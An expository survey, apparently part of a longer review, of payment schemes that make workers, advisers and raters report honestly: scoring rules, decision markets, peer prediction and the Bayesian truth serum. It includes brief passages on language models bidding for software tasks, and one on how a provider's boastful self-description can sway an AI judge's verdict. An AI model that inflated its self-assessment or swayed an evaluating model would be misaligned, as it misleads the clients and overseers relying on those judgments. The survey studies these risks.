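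In *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016) study payments like these when people may care about who works with whom, as in ride-sharing, where a driver may prefer one passenger to another. They prove that honesty is an ex post equilibrium in every such case if and only if everyone is risk-neutral about everyone's success. Here, risk-neutral means that if only Ann's chance of success changes, the value each person places on the plan changes linearly with it.

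The reason is that the average payment rises or falls in a straight line with the chance of success. If someone values a 90% chance of success less than nine-tenths as much as a certain success, the average payment no longer matches the total value that the client is trying to maximise, and in some cases a worker can gain by lying. A worker who dislikes losing money may also misreport. A worker with a 0.75 chance of success who faces Ben's claim of 0.7 expects to gain $5. If losses hurt him twice as much as gains please him, the contract feels like a loss of $12.50. He will claim less than 0.7 to avoid it, and the job will go to Ben, who is less able.

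### When others report on a worker

So far, only Ann has reported on her competence. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, argue that this is a serious drawback, because a worker may misjudge his own ability or count as a success what a client would call a failure. A client who has hired Ann ten times could also learn a lot from one who has hired her fifty times. Their mechanisms therefore let everyone report on everyone and combine the reports into a single estimate for each worker, called trust.

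This breaks the second-price contract. The price Ann pays for the job is Ben's estimated chance of success, and she now helps set that estimate. She gets the job more cheaply by calling Ben hopeless.

The solution is to calculate the price as if Ann had given her rivals the worst possible rating, so that nothing she says can lower it. Her opinion of Ben still influences who gets the job, but her pay depends on how the work turns out, so she wants the client to choose well. Ramchurn and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. They also show that finding the best assignment is computationally hard in general, though their program handled 50 workers and six tasks within a minute.

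Zhao and colleagues extend their straight-line condition to the way the client combines opinions. Honesty remains an equilibrium if the combined estimate changes in a straight line with each opinion while the others stay fixed. Weighted averages and products meet this condition. The median doesn't, because changing one opinion may have no effect until it passes another.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

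Now suppose the client asks a single adviser about all the workers. The adviser gives a probability for each, and the client hires the worker with the highest. She sees how that worker does but never finds out how the others would have done, so she can score only one of the adviser's forecasts.

Some proper scoring rules then reward bad advice. Suppose Dan, who succeeds 5% of the time, also applies, and the client pays the adviser the symmetric score 1 − (r − s)². If the adviser is honest, the client hires Ann, and the adviser expects 0.91. If he instead reports 0.05 for Dan and zero for everyone else, she hires Dan, and the adviser expects 0.95. He expects more because Dan, though the worst worker, is the easiest to forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Othman and Sandholm with proving that no score treating success and failure alike can prevent this if the client always picks the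 option that looks best.

The score 2rs − r² does prevent it. If the adviser is accurate about the worker who gets the job, he expects p², which is highest when that worker is Ann. So he wants the client to hire Ann, and he wants to state her chances correctly. But he doesn't care what he says about Ben and Cal, as long as both forecasts are below 0.9. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) generalises Othman and Sandholm's result and proves that no score can remove this indifference. If the client always takes the best-looking option, forecasts about the others can affect the adviser's pay only by changing her choice.

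She may not need those forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that she can ask the adviser to name only the best option, and designs a payment that makes an honest recommendation the most profitable one. This works for many kinds of client, including any who wants the highest expected value. The simplest such payment is a share of whatever she earns, which gives the adviser a reason to recommend Ann but no reason to report Ann's chance of success accurately.

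The problem is worse when there are several advisers. In a *decision market*, an idea of Robin Hanson's, advisers take turns revising a public set of forecasts. The client acts on the final set, and each adviser is paid the amount by which their revision improved the score of the chosen option's forecast. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. In the current forecasts, solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind has a two-fifths chance. The last adviser agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance.

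The market pays her for pointing out that solar is a bad investment only if the company chooses solar. If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 on the quadratic score for her correction.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best for every forecast only if each option has some chance of being chosen. The client must then divide the score for the chosen option's forecast by the chance she had of choosing it. If she would hire Ben only 1% of the time, she multiplies the score for his forecast by 100 when she does. On average, every forecast then counts as much as if she had tried all the options. Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant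 with time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question might be graded, and the less likely ones carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

The client can make her favourite option as likely as she wants, short of certainty, but she has to follow the draw even when that means hiring Dan. The payments also become extreme. Under 2rs − r², with a unit of $100, an adviser who gives Ben a 70% chance owes $49 if Ben fails, or $4,900 once the payment is multiplied by 100.

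Two later proposals avoid the random choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* has at least two advisers compete for a fixed total, so that one adviser's gain is the others' loss. The client takes the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option with the best one. An adviser can no longer profit by steering the client to an option that is easy to forecast, because that helps his rivals just as much. If one adviser reports too low a figure for Ann, another can report her true figure, get her hired and win on accuracy. The paper proves that the client makes the right choice in any equilibrium.

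*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring the advisers against something the client already knows. She might give a worker a short test, keep the result to herself and ask the advisers to predict it. She can then score them without hiring anyone, so she is free to choose the best option every time. But she needs relevant evidence of her own, and the advisers have to trust her to report it truthfully.

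### Advisers who care about the choice

All these advisers care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the adviser a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor wants to hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The forecaster she consults is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. Unlike the worker's success, the weather doesn't depend on her decision, so she can always score the forecast.

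Suppose she rents the hall if the forecast is 50% or more, the kickback is $20, and she pays the forecaster $100 times the quadratic score. If he thinks the chance of rain is 40%, saying 50% costs him $1 in expected score and earns him $20. He will say 50% whenever he thinks the chance is between about 5% and 50%, so she learns little from that report, whereas a steady stake made every report too high by the same small amount.

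The remedy, as with a steady stake, is to charge him for the benefit, so she subtracts the kickback from his pay whenever she rents the hall. Boutilier proves that a rule makes honesty optimal only if it is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision taken. If a high report of his own competence wins Cal a permanent post, the client must charge him what the post is worth to him. She may also have to raise the score's general level so that experts agree to take part.

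The client needs to know how large the benefit is. If she knows each benefit only to within δ, an expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. If δ is $2, for example, the forecaster can gain at most $4, so under the $100 score he will never report a forecast more than 0.2 from what he believes. Raising the score to $400 halves that distance. Boutilier adds that an expert gains only from misreports that move a forecast from near the client's cut-off to the other side of it. These do limited harm, because near the cut-off she is almost indifferent between her options.

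A client who approves workers based on their claims creates the stake herself, whereas in Boutilier's model it comes from outside. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a principal who chooses both the score and the approval rule, and finds that her best approval rule destroys the incentive for honesty that the score provides.

### Workers who do not know how able they are

At best, each of these payments gets people to report what they believe. If Cal mistakenly believes that he succeeds 95% of the time, he will outbid Ann under the second-price contract, expecting to earn $5. But he will lose $40 on average, and the client will have the wrong worker.

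In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own performance well enough to take part in such auctions. They gave six models 93 software-repair tasks. Before each attempt, they asked the model to estimate its chance of solving the task in one try and the number of tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) it would use. They then compared these estimates with actual attempts.

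To simulate an auction, they set each model's bid at the lowest payment for success that would let it break even by its own estimates, given a $2 penalty for failure. They drew a price between zero and $1 at random and gave the model the job if its bid was below the price. This is the single-applicant contract with a random price, so honest bids are optimal. As a benchmark, they calculated what a model would earn if its estimates identified exactly which tasks it could solve.

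| Model | Stated chance of success (average) | Actual success rate | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
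| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models were about equally able, but their confidence differed widely and largely decided which of them won. With a $2 penalty and a top price of $1, a model can win only if it estimates its chance of success at more than two-thirds. GPT-5.2 usually gave a lower estimate, so it won almost no jobs, although it could solve four tasks in five. Gemini solved just as many and won most of its auctions. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute its high profit to aggressive bidding, since its forecasts were poor.

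Four of the six models would have forecast more accurately by giving their overall success rate for every task, and the two Claude models did only slightly better than that baseline. The models also badly underestimated how many tokens they would use. Gemini expected to use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the models that seemed underconfident. They could run tests and revise their work during the attempts, but the question they answered beforehand described the task without mentioning these tools. All six models also date from 2025, and newer ones may estimate their own abilities more accurately.

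Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its own record on the other tasks, including how over- or underconfident it had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, and the calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But the average profit hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082. The reports were now about right on average, but they still didn't distinguish the tasks a model would fail from those it would complete.

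In a separate trial, the models bid for 50 tasks, and a second model could try when the first failed. The bidding system solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another. The group solved 27 when a single model assigned the tasks instead, and 28 when the models saw their own records before bidding. Since the bidding system's two runs differed by six tasks, these results don't show that one method is better than another.

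### Markets for AI agents

A client can also rely on workers' records instead of their claims. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a market in which language models with hidden skills bid for work. The models name only a price, and the platform ranks them by that price and by a public reputation based on past performance, so they can't win work just by claiming they can do it.

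Self-knowledge still matters in this market, because each model has to decide which jobs to bid for and when to train instead. Models whose written reasoning showed an accurate view of their own skills tended to earn more. The models also spent more time training when their pay depended on the quality of their work. Under a flat fee, good work raised their earnings only later, through reputation.

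On other platforms, providers do describe their own skills, and a language model may read the description, choose the provider and later judge the work. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) warns that the description may then influence the judgment as well as the choice. The second-price contract assumes that s depends only on the work. If a boastful description makes the judge more likely to record a success, the provider has a new reason to boast.

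Della Penna works out how much of this influence honesty can survive. Let γ be what a provider would lose by lying if the judge were unaffected by the description, and D the most it could gain from changing the client's decision. Let L measure how strongly pay depends on the judge's verdict, and ε how far the description can shift the probabilities of the possible verdicts. Honesty remains optimal if

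γ > D + 2Lε.

If L is $100 and ε is 0.05, the influence on the judge can offset $10 of the incentive to be honest. The client can overcome D by raising all the payments, because γ rises with them. But L rises in the same proportion, so higher pay doesn't help against a judge whom the provider can sway. The client has to reduce ε, for example by having someone who hasn't read the description judge a random sample of the jobs.

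## Peer prediction: comparing reports when nothing can be checked

A client who sees neither outcomes nor audit results can still compare reports. In peer prediction, the client pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method as a way to get honest reviews of things like restaurants, films and research proposals. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply it to language models, because good supervision is often unavailable for difficult tasks.

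Paying people when their reports agree can give them a reason to lie. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer suspects that the product is bad, but still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If she is paid for agreeing with the next buyer, she will say that she was satisfied.

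Peer prediction avoids this in three steps.

1. Each person reports their *signal*, which is what they privately observed.
2. The principal works out what someone with that signal should expect a chosen peer to report. She uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.
3. She treats the result as the person's forecast and pays for it with a proper scoring rule, using the peer's actual report as the outcome.

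In the example, the principal converts a report of "dissatisfied" into a 54% forecast that the next buyer will be satisfied, and "satisfied" into a 71% forecast. The dissatisfied buyer believes the first forecast, so she wants the principal to score her on that one. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the principal to do it correctly.

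Honesty is a *strict* Nash equilibrium, meaning that a worker's only best response to an honest peer is to be honest too. If the peer is honest, the peer's report is the peer's signal. An honest report from the worker then leads the principal to the forecast that the worker actually believes. A false report leads her to a different forecast, which earns the worker less on average under a strictly proper rule.

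The proof relies on two main assumptions. First, different signals must lead to different beliefs about the peer, which requires the kind of correlation that let the principal pay higher-ability workers more without seeing any outcomes. Second, the workers must share a *common prior*, and the principal must know it. This means the workers start with the same probabilities for the product's quality and for what buyers experience at each level of quality.

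People can also report in turn, with each report scored against the next. But the last person's report has no later report to be scored against, so that person has no reason to be honest. The second-to-last person is then scored against an unreliable report, and the incentive to be honest can fail all the way back to the first person. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues propose collecting the last three reports in secret and scoring them against each other in a ring.

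### Two graduates of one course

A worker's own competence can serve as the signal if it is informative about a peer's. Suppose Eve and Finn took the same course, which was equally likely to be good or bad. A good course makes a graduate competent with probability 0.8, and a bad one with probability 0.2.

If Eve is competent, she gives the course an 80% chance of having been good. She therefore gives Finn a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 chance of being competent. If she is incompetent, she gives him a 0.32 chance. The client turns Eve's report into one of these two forecasts and pays the symmetric quadratic score,

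1 − (1 − q)²,

where q is the probability that the forecast gave to what Finn in fact reported.

| | Finn says "competent" | Finn says "incompetent" | Average if Eve is competent and Finn honest | Average if Eve is incompetent and Finn honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve says "competent" | 0.8976 | 0.5376 | 0.7824 | 0.6528 |
| Eve says "incompetent" | 0.5376 | 0.8976 | 0.6528 | 0.7824 |

Honesty earns 0.7824 on average and lying 0.6528. The difference, 0.1296, is the square of the gap between the two forecasts.

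Under this score, Eve earns the same for an honest report whether she is competent or not. The client learns who is competent but doesn't pay more for it. Suppose she adds a bonus b for anyone who claims to be competent, and multiplies the score by k. If Eve is incompetent, a false claim now gains her b and costs her 0.1296k on average. Honesty stays an equilibrium only if

0.1296k ≥ b.

A bonus of $40 therefore requires a k of about $309. Miller and colleagues use the same scaling to outweigh outside stakes, such as a bribe from a vendor, as long as the principal knows how large those stakes might be.

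The client can reduce the cost by subtracting the lower score, 0.5376k, from every payment. The client then pays $111 if the two reports match and nothing if they don't, plus the bonus. An honest graduate then expects $76 if incompetent and $116 if competent.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) derives the cheapest payments that make every lie cost at least a given amount without using fines. For two graduates and a cost of $40 per lie, the formula gives this same $111 for a match. With a third graduate, the cheapest rule pays $111 only if all three reports agree. An honest graduate's expected payment, before any bonus, then falls from $76 to $58.

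Like other strictly proper scores, this one gives Eve a reason to find out whether she is competent. If she doesn't know, either answer earns her 0.7176k on average, 0.0648k less than if she found out and reported honestly. With k at $309, she would pay up to $20 for a practice test. But the $40 bonus cancels this incentive exactly, because she can be sure of the bonus if she skips the test and claims competence, but would earn it only half the time if she took the test and reported honestly.

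### Equilibria that carry no information

Suppose Finn claims to be competent whatever the truth is. If Eve makes the same claim, the client gives her a 68% forecast that Finn will claim competence, which he always does, so she scores 0.8976. If she says she is incompetent, she scores 0.5376. She therefore does best to claim competence whatever the truth is, and neither gains by deviating.

This uninformative equilibrium pays better than honesty, even before the bonus. With the payments above, Eve and Finn get $151 each, compared with an average of $96 if both are honest. It is also an equilibrium for both to always say "incompetent", unless the bonus is larger than 0.36k.

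Eve and Finn can even settle on saying the opposite of the truth. If Finn does this, an incompetent Eve expects him to claim competence 68% of the time, which is what a competent Eve would expect if he were honest. She therefore does best to claim competence too. The client pays the bonus to the wrong people, and she cannot tell from the reports, because good and bad courses are equally likely. In this example, no change to the payments can remove the reversed equilibrium without also removing the honest one.

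Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that uninformative equilibria exist under any payment rule, not just this score, when workers choose from a finite list of reports and the principal can only compare those reports. Suppose the workers ignore their signals and treat their reports as moves in a game in which the payment rule sets the payoffs. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, though the players may have to choose their moves at random. If all the workers play that equilibrium whatever their signals, none of them has a reason to deviate, because their signals don't affect their pay.

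Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) say in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty usually isn't the best-paid equilibrium. They look for ways to make it the one people naturally choose.

Miller and colleagues propose making the workers fund each other's scores. With three or more workers, each can receive their own score minus that of another worker whose score they can't influence. The payments then add up to zero, so the workers can't all gain by colluding. But the bonus for claiming competence makes collusion profitable again, because everyone collects it if everyone claims competence, whereas only about half would if they were honest. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing each worker's peer at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for two workers to arrange matching answers.

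### Payments that resist collusion

With only one peer, the client has to reward agreement. To make honesty strictly best on a yes-or-no question, "competent" must pay more than "incompetent" when the peer says "competent", and less when the peer says "incompetent". If one answer paid more whatever the peer said, everyone would give it. Jurca and Faltings point out that it is then an equilibrium for everyone to always say "competent", or for everyone to always say "incompetent", and that at least one of these equilibria pays more than honesty.

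With more peers, the client can make it less profitable for everyone to claim competence than for everyone to be honest. Suppose four graduates took the course, and the client pays a graduate whose claim matches exactly two of the other three. An honest graduate has a 33% chance of being paid and a liar 15%, so a payment of about $231 makes a lie cost $40 on average. If all four claim competence, each matches three others and nobody gets the $231. This is still an equilibrium, because they all collect the $40 bonus and none gains by deviating alone. But they would all expect more if everyone were honest, since even an incompetent graduate could then expect $76.

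The client can also pay a lone dissenter more than the bonus to try to remove the equilibria in which all workers give the same answer. Jurca and Faltings prove that she needs at least four workers to remove all of them.

Even then, workers who can assign roles before they learn their signals can always find another equilibrium. For example, if the client pays lone dissenters, three graduates can agree to always claim competence while the fourth always says "incompetent". Each of the three matches two others and gets the full payment, and the fourth gets the dissenter's payment. This may be harder to arrange, because someone has to accept the lower payment.

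If the workers can talk to each other after learning their signals, no payment rule makes honesty strictly best. Suppose Eve finds out that exactly two of the others will claim competence. Her pay then depends only on her own claim, so the same claim pays more whether or not she is competent.

The client is in a stronger position if some workers are sure to be honest, even if she can't tell which ones. Jurca and Faltings look for payments that make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders say. They prove that no such payments exist once colluders make up more than half of the group. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, protection against collusion cost little extra when fewer than a third of the workers colluded, but the cost rose steeply beyond that.

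### Paying for agreement anyway

Some systems reward only agreement and still collect useful answers. In the ESP Game, two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. By 2013 it had collected labels for more than 100 million images. Waggoner and Chen call this kind of scheme *output agreement*. The principal doesn't need to know the players' prior or how their signals are related.

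They prove that output agreement can elicit the best answer given the players' common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. Knowledge that only one player has may be lost. In a version of one of their examples, two players name a hidden shape and earn a point if they agree. The shape is a star 40% of the time, a small triangle 35% and a large triangle 25%. The first player can tell a star from a triangle but can't judge size. The second recognises a large triangle but can't tell a small one from a star.

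An honest second player says "triangle" only when he sees a large triangle, because otherwise a star is more likely. When the first player sees a triangle, there is a 58% chance that it is small and that the second player will say "star". So she says "star" even then, and he does best to say "star" every time. Both end up always saying "star", although the shape is usually a triangle and the first player always knows when it is.

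This loss matters little for labelling pictures, because most players can recognise a dog. It matters more for Eve and Finn, because the course's reputation is common knowledge but their competence is not. Paying them for agreement makes honesty an equilibrium only because the numbers in the example are symmetric. If most graduates were competent even after a bad course, an incompetent Eve would expect Finn to claim competence and would claim it too.

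Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best in every situation unless it accounts for how the workers' information is related. If Eve is the only one who knows anything, the others report the same thing whatever she has seen, so the same report always pays her most.

### Which equilibrium people choose

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on which equilibrium people reach under peer prediction. They recruited 1,988 players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each round, every player in a group privately received a sweet from the same house, then claimed to have either M&M's or gummy bears. The house was equally likely to be one that gave M&M's 20% of the time or one that gave them 70% of the time. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet.

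Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Gao and colleagues tested four sets of payments, with about 100 groups for each, and used a statistical model to infer the players' strategies from their claims.

| Payment rule | Groups that settled on fixed answers | Groups that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| One peer: $1.50 for agreeing on M&M's, $1.20 on gummy bears | 46% (all M&M's) | About 5% |
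| One peer: $1.50 for any agreement | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| Three peers: no equilibrium in which all give the same answer | Under 5% | None |
| Three peers: only $0.15 each if all give the same answer | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, honest reports would have paid $0.91 on average, while always saying "M&M's" paid $1.50. Under the second, always saying "M&M's" and always saying "gummy bears" paid the same. Many groups chose gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet, and some players said afterwards that they had done so deliberately.

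The last two rules, which Gao and colleagues based on Jurca and Faltings' work, stopped most groups from settling on fixed answers. But they didn't make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players gave nearly random answers, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15 to 20% under the first, third and fourth rules. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may have led people who would otherwise have told the truth to look for profitable lies.

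The experiment was a hard test for peer prediction in some ways. Honesty took no effort, so the payments weren't needed to overcome laziness. Playing repeatedly with the same partners also made coordination easier, and Gao and colleagues would like a test that reshuffles the groups after each round. The success of flat pay is also of limited use to a client who wants to pay competent graduates more, because the players had no reason to prefer one sweet to the other, whereas Eve gets $40 more for saying she is competent.

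### Doing without a known prior

To turn Eve's report into the right forecast, the client must know what Eve believes about Finn. Suppose Eve is incompetent but has learned from a teacher that the course was good, so she gives Finn an 80% chance of being competent. If she reports honestly, the client assigns her a forecast of 32%. If she lies, the client assigns her 68%, which is much closer to what she believes. She expects to earn 0.8256 by lying and 0.6096 by being honest, so she lies even without a bonus.

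Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings and letting people report any other relevant information. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that past ratings are reliable only if people were already honest, in which case the principal had no problem to solve. Past ratings also don't help if people's priors differ.

Asking Eve to forecast Finn's report isn't enough either. If she gives him a 34% chance of being competent, she may be an incompetent graduate who thought well of the course or a competent one who thought badly of it. The client needs to know which, because she uses Eve's competence to score someone else.

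Witkowski and Parkes' solution is to ask for the forecast twice, before and after the person sees their signal. In their example, a customer buying a camera online says there is a 59% chance that another buyer will be happy with it. The camera arrives, she is disappointed, and she lowers the figure to 34%. The principal infers from the drop that her signal was bad. The principal infers another buyer's signal from that buyer's two forecasts in the same way, and uses it to pay the customer a proper score for each of hers. Honesty is then strictly best if the other buyer is honest, whatever prior either of them has.

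In a simpler version, the second report is just the signal. The principal takes the first forecast, y, and moves it towards the signal, x, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. She then scores

(1 − 2δ)y + 2δx

with the quadratic rule, where δ is a small number that she chooses. She no longer needs to know the prior, but δ must not exceed the difference that the signal makes to anyone's forecast. If δ is too large, the adjustment overshoots what people believe, and they may do better to misreport.

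Suppose the client asks Eve for her first forecast when she enrols, and Eve honestly gives Finn a 50% chance of becoming competent. With δ at 0.18, the forecast rises to 68% if Eve later claims to be competent and falls to 32% if she claims to be incompetent. The payments are the same as before, although the client never learned how good courses of either kind are.

However, the extra report lets Eve prepare a lie. If she plans to claim competence whatever happens, she can start with a forecast of about 22%, which her later claim raises to 50%. She then expects a score of 0.75k, only 0.0324k less than if she is honest throughout. The lie gains her the bonus in the half of cases where she turns out to be incompetent, or b/2 on average. To deter it, 0.0648k must be at least b, so a $40 bonus requires a k of about $617, twice as much as before.

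Both versions work only for yes-or-no signals, and the principal must get the first report before the person sees the signal. A travel site can ask when a customer books a hotel and again after the stay. But Ann, Ben and Cal already know how able they are when the client meets them, so she can't get the first report in time. If the workers share a prior that the client doesn't know, she can instead use the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't need an earlier report.

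## The Bayesian truth serum and claims to knowledge

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The principal pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score of an answer as

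log (share who gave the answer ÷ geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it).

The predictions earn a separate score for accuracy under the logarithmic rule, so people have a reason to state those honestly too.

Suppose several hundred people took the same course as Eve and Finn, and that 80% of them are competent if the course was good and 20% if it was bad. An honest competent graduate predicts that 68% will claim competence, and an incompetent one predicts 32%. If the course was good, the geometric mean of these predictions is 58.5%, so a claim of competence scores ln(0.8/0.585) = 0.31. Eve doesn't know whether the course was good, so she averages the score over the two cases.

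| | Score if the course was good | Score if it was bad | Average if Eve is competent | Average if Eve is incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve says "competent" | 0.31 | −0.62 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Eve says "incompetent" | −0.62 | 0.31 | −0.43 | 0.13 |

If she lies, she gets 0.56 less on average. The predictions give the client what she needs, so she never has to know how good either kind of course was.

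If Eve is competent, she expects 68% of the others to be competent too. She also knows that her incompetent classmates predicted only 32%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 56%. She therefore expects her honest answer to be more common than predicted. An incompetent Eve reasons the same way about the answer "incompetent".

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium rewrites the score as a logarithmic score for a forecast. Let g be the course's quality, a Eve's answer and c a classmate's competence. In a large honest group, the share who give answer a is P(a | g), and the classmate predicted P(a | c). If the course is the only thing that links the graduates' competence, Bayes' rule gives

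P(a | g) / P(a | c) = P(g | a, c) / P(g | c).

Eve's score is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over her classmates. She can't affect P(g | c). The other term, P(g | a, c), is the probability that someone who knew her answer and the classmate's competence would assign to the course's true quality. If Eve answers honestly, this is the forecast she would make after learning c. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so no other answer can give her a higher score on average.

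The score for an honest answer is therefore the amount of evidence it adds about the course to what a classmate already knows. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to the training of language models, uses this quantity as an upper bound on the score. If Eve's competence were no evidence about the course, an honest answer would score zero, and lying would not lower her score.

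### Paying more for competence

Suppose the client pays k dollars per point and adds a $40 bonus for anyone who claims competence. Honesty remains an equilibrium if 0.56k ≥ 40, so k must be at least about $71. If the client gives the two scores equal weight, they add up to zero across the group, and she pays only the bonuses. But an honest, incompetent graduate of a good course owes about $79, because her answer was unexpectedly rare and her prediction was poor. Under limited liability, the client would have to add that much to everyone's pay.

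Unlike payment for agreement, the serum also makes honesty the better choice for people who expect to be in the minority. Suppose a good course makes 90% of graduates competent and a bad one 60%. Eve, an incompetent graduate, then expects 66% of the others to be competent, but her expected score under the serum is 0.17 if she tells the truth and −0.12 if she lies.

However, the incompetent graduates now expect to score about 0.18 points more in total than the competent ones. To support the $40 bonus, k must be about $135, which makes this advantage worth $24. Competent graduates then end up only $16 ahead.

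### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that people start with the same prior and update it only on their own answer, so everyone who gives the same answer should make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec doubt that many people have such a prior, and note that like-minded people's predictions vary a good deal in practice. As with peer prediction, an incompetent Eve would do better to lie if she had learned from a teacher that the course was probably good.

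The assumption that people treat their own answer as evidence about others has better support. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Greene and House, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" thought more of their peers would be willing than unwilling students did. Psychologists called this a false consensus effect, but Robyn Dawes later argued that it is reasonable to learn from one's own choice as a sample of one.

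Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that researchers could easily check whether people who give the same answer make the same predictions, but found no study that reported doing so. Lehmann also describes a survey of energy experts in which the scores made little sense. Forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11 to 25% or by more than 50% would have scored well, but a forecast between the two would have scored below zero.

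The original formula also needs a large group, because each answer affects the share that the client scores it against. In a group of n people, the effect is of order 1/n. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* scores 64 responses at a time and has to correct for this effect. Prelec also gave a formula for groups as small as three. It compares people in pairs and leaves both members of each pair out when calculating the shares. *Eliciting health beliefs* objects that predicting everyone else's answers is extra work and makes the method harder to understand. Like peer prediction, the serum also has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

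### Claims to recognise invented names

Weaver and Prelec tested the serum on claims of knowledge. They gave people lists of names and terms from fields such as philosophy and the life sciences, and asked which ones they recognised. The participants didn't know that a third of the items were invented. Anyone who claimed to recognise an invented item had either lied or made a mistake.

In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities saw 72 items, 24 of them invented. They said whether they recognised each item and estimated how many of the others would claim to recognise it. Some participants received truth-serum scores, and each person in the top third won $25. The experimenters told them that the scoring method rewarded honesty and came from a paper in *Science*, but did not explain how it worked. The other participants had a one-third chance of winning $25 in a draw. In each group,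 some people also received 10 cents for every item they said they recognised.

In the second experiment, 117 students took part online and saw 60 items, 20 of them invented. This time the serum paid $1.50 per point, and after each item the students saw what each answer would have earned. The bonus for claiming an item was 25 cents.

| Payment | First experiment: real items claimed | First experiment: invented items claimed | Second experiment: real items claimed | Second experiment: invented items claimed |
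|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serum, no bonus | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Bonus only | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Serum only | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Serum and bonus | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The bonus alone more than doubled the false claims in both experiments. When the serum was also used, the bonus had almost no effect. People scored with the serum still claimed nearly as many real items as people with neither incentive, so the serum didn't just make them cautious.

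In the first experiment, participants with both incentives scored −0.93 on average when they claimed an invented item and 0.27 when they didn't. Weaver and Prelec calculated that in the group with only the bonus, claiming an invented item would have scored 0.23 and not claiming it 0.08. The serum gives honest answers the higher score only if enough other participants are honest. In this group, false claims were more common than people predicted, so the serum would have rewarded them.

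The stakes also favoured honesty. People with both incentives in the first experiment claimed about 30 items and earned $3.03 in bonuses. They could have earned another $4.17 by claiming all 72, but a one-third chance of the $25 prize was worth $8.33. Weaver and Prelec set the amounts so that anyone who believed the promise about honesty would do better by being honest. In the second experiment, someone with both incentives who claimed everything would have earned 8 cents per item, whereas the group averaged 35 cents. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the bonus were worth more than the reward for honesty. A client who gives Cal $40 for a false claim would have to raise the scores to match.

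The serum also can't correct honest mistakes. In the second experiment, 54% of the people paid by the serum alone claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because it looks like "interjection".

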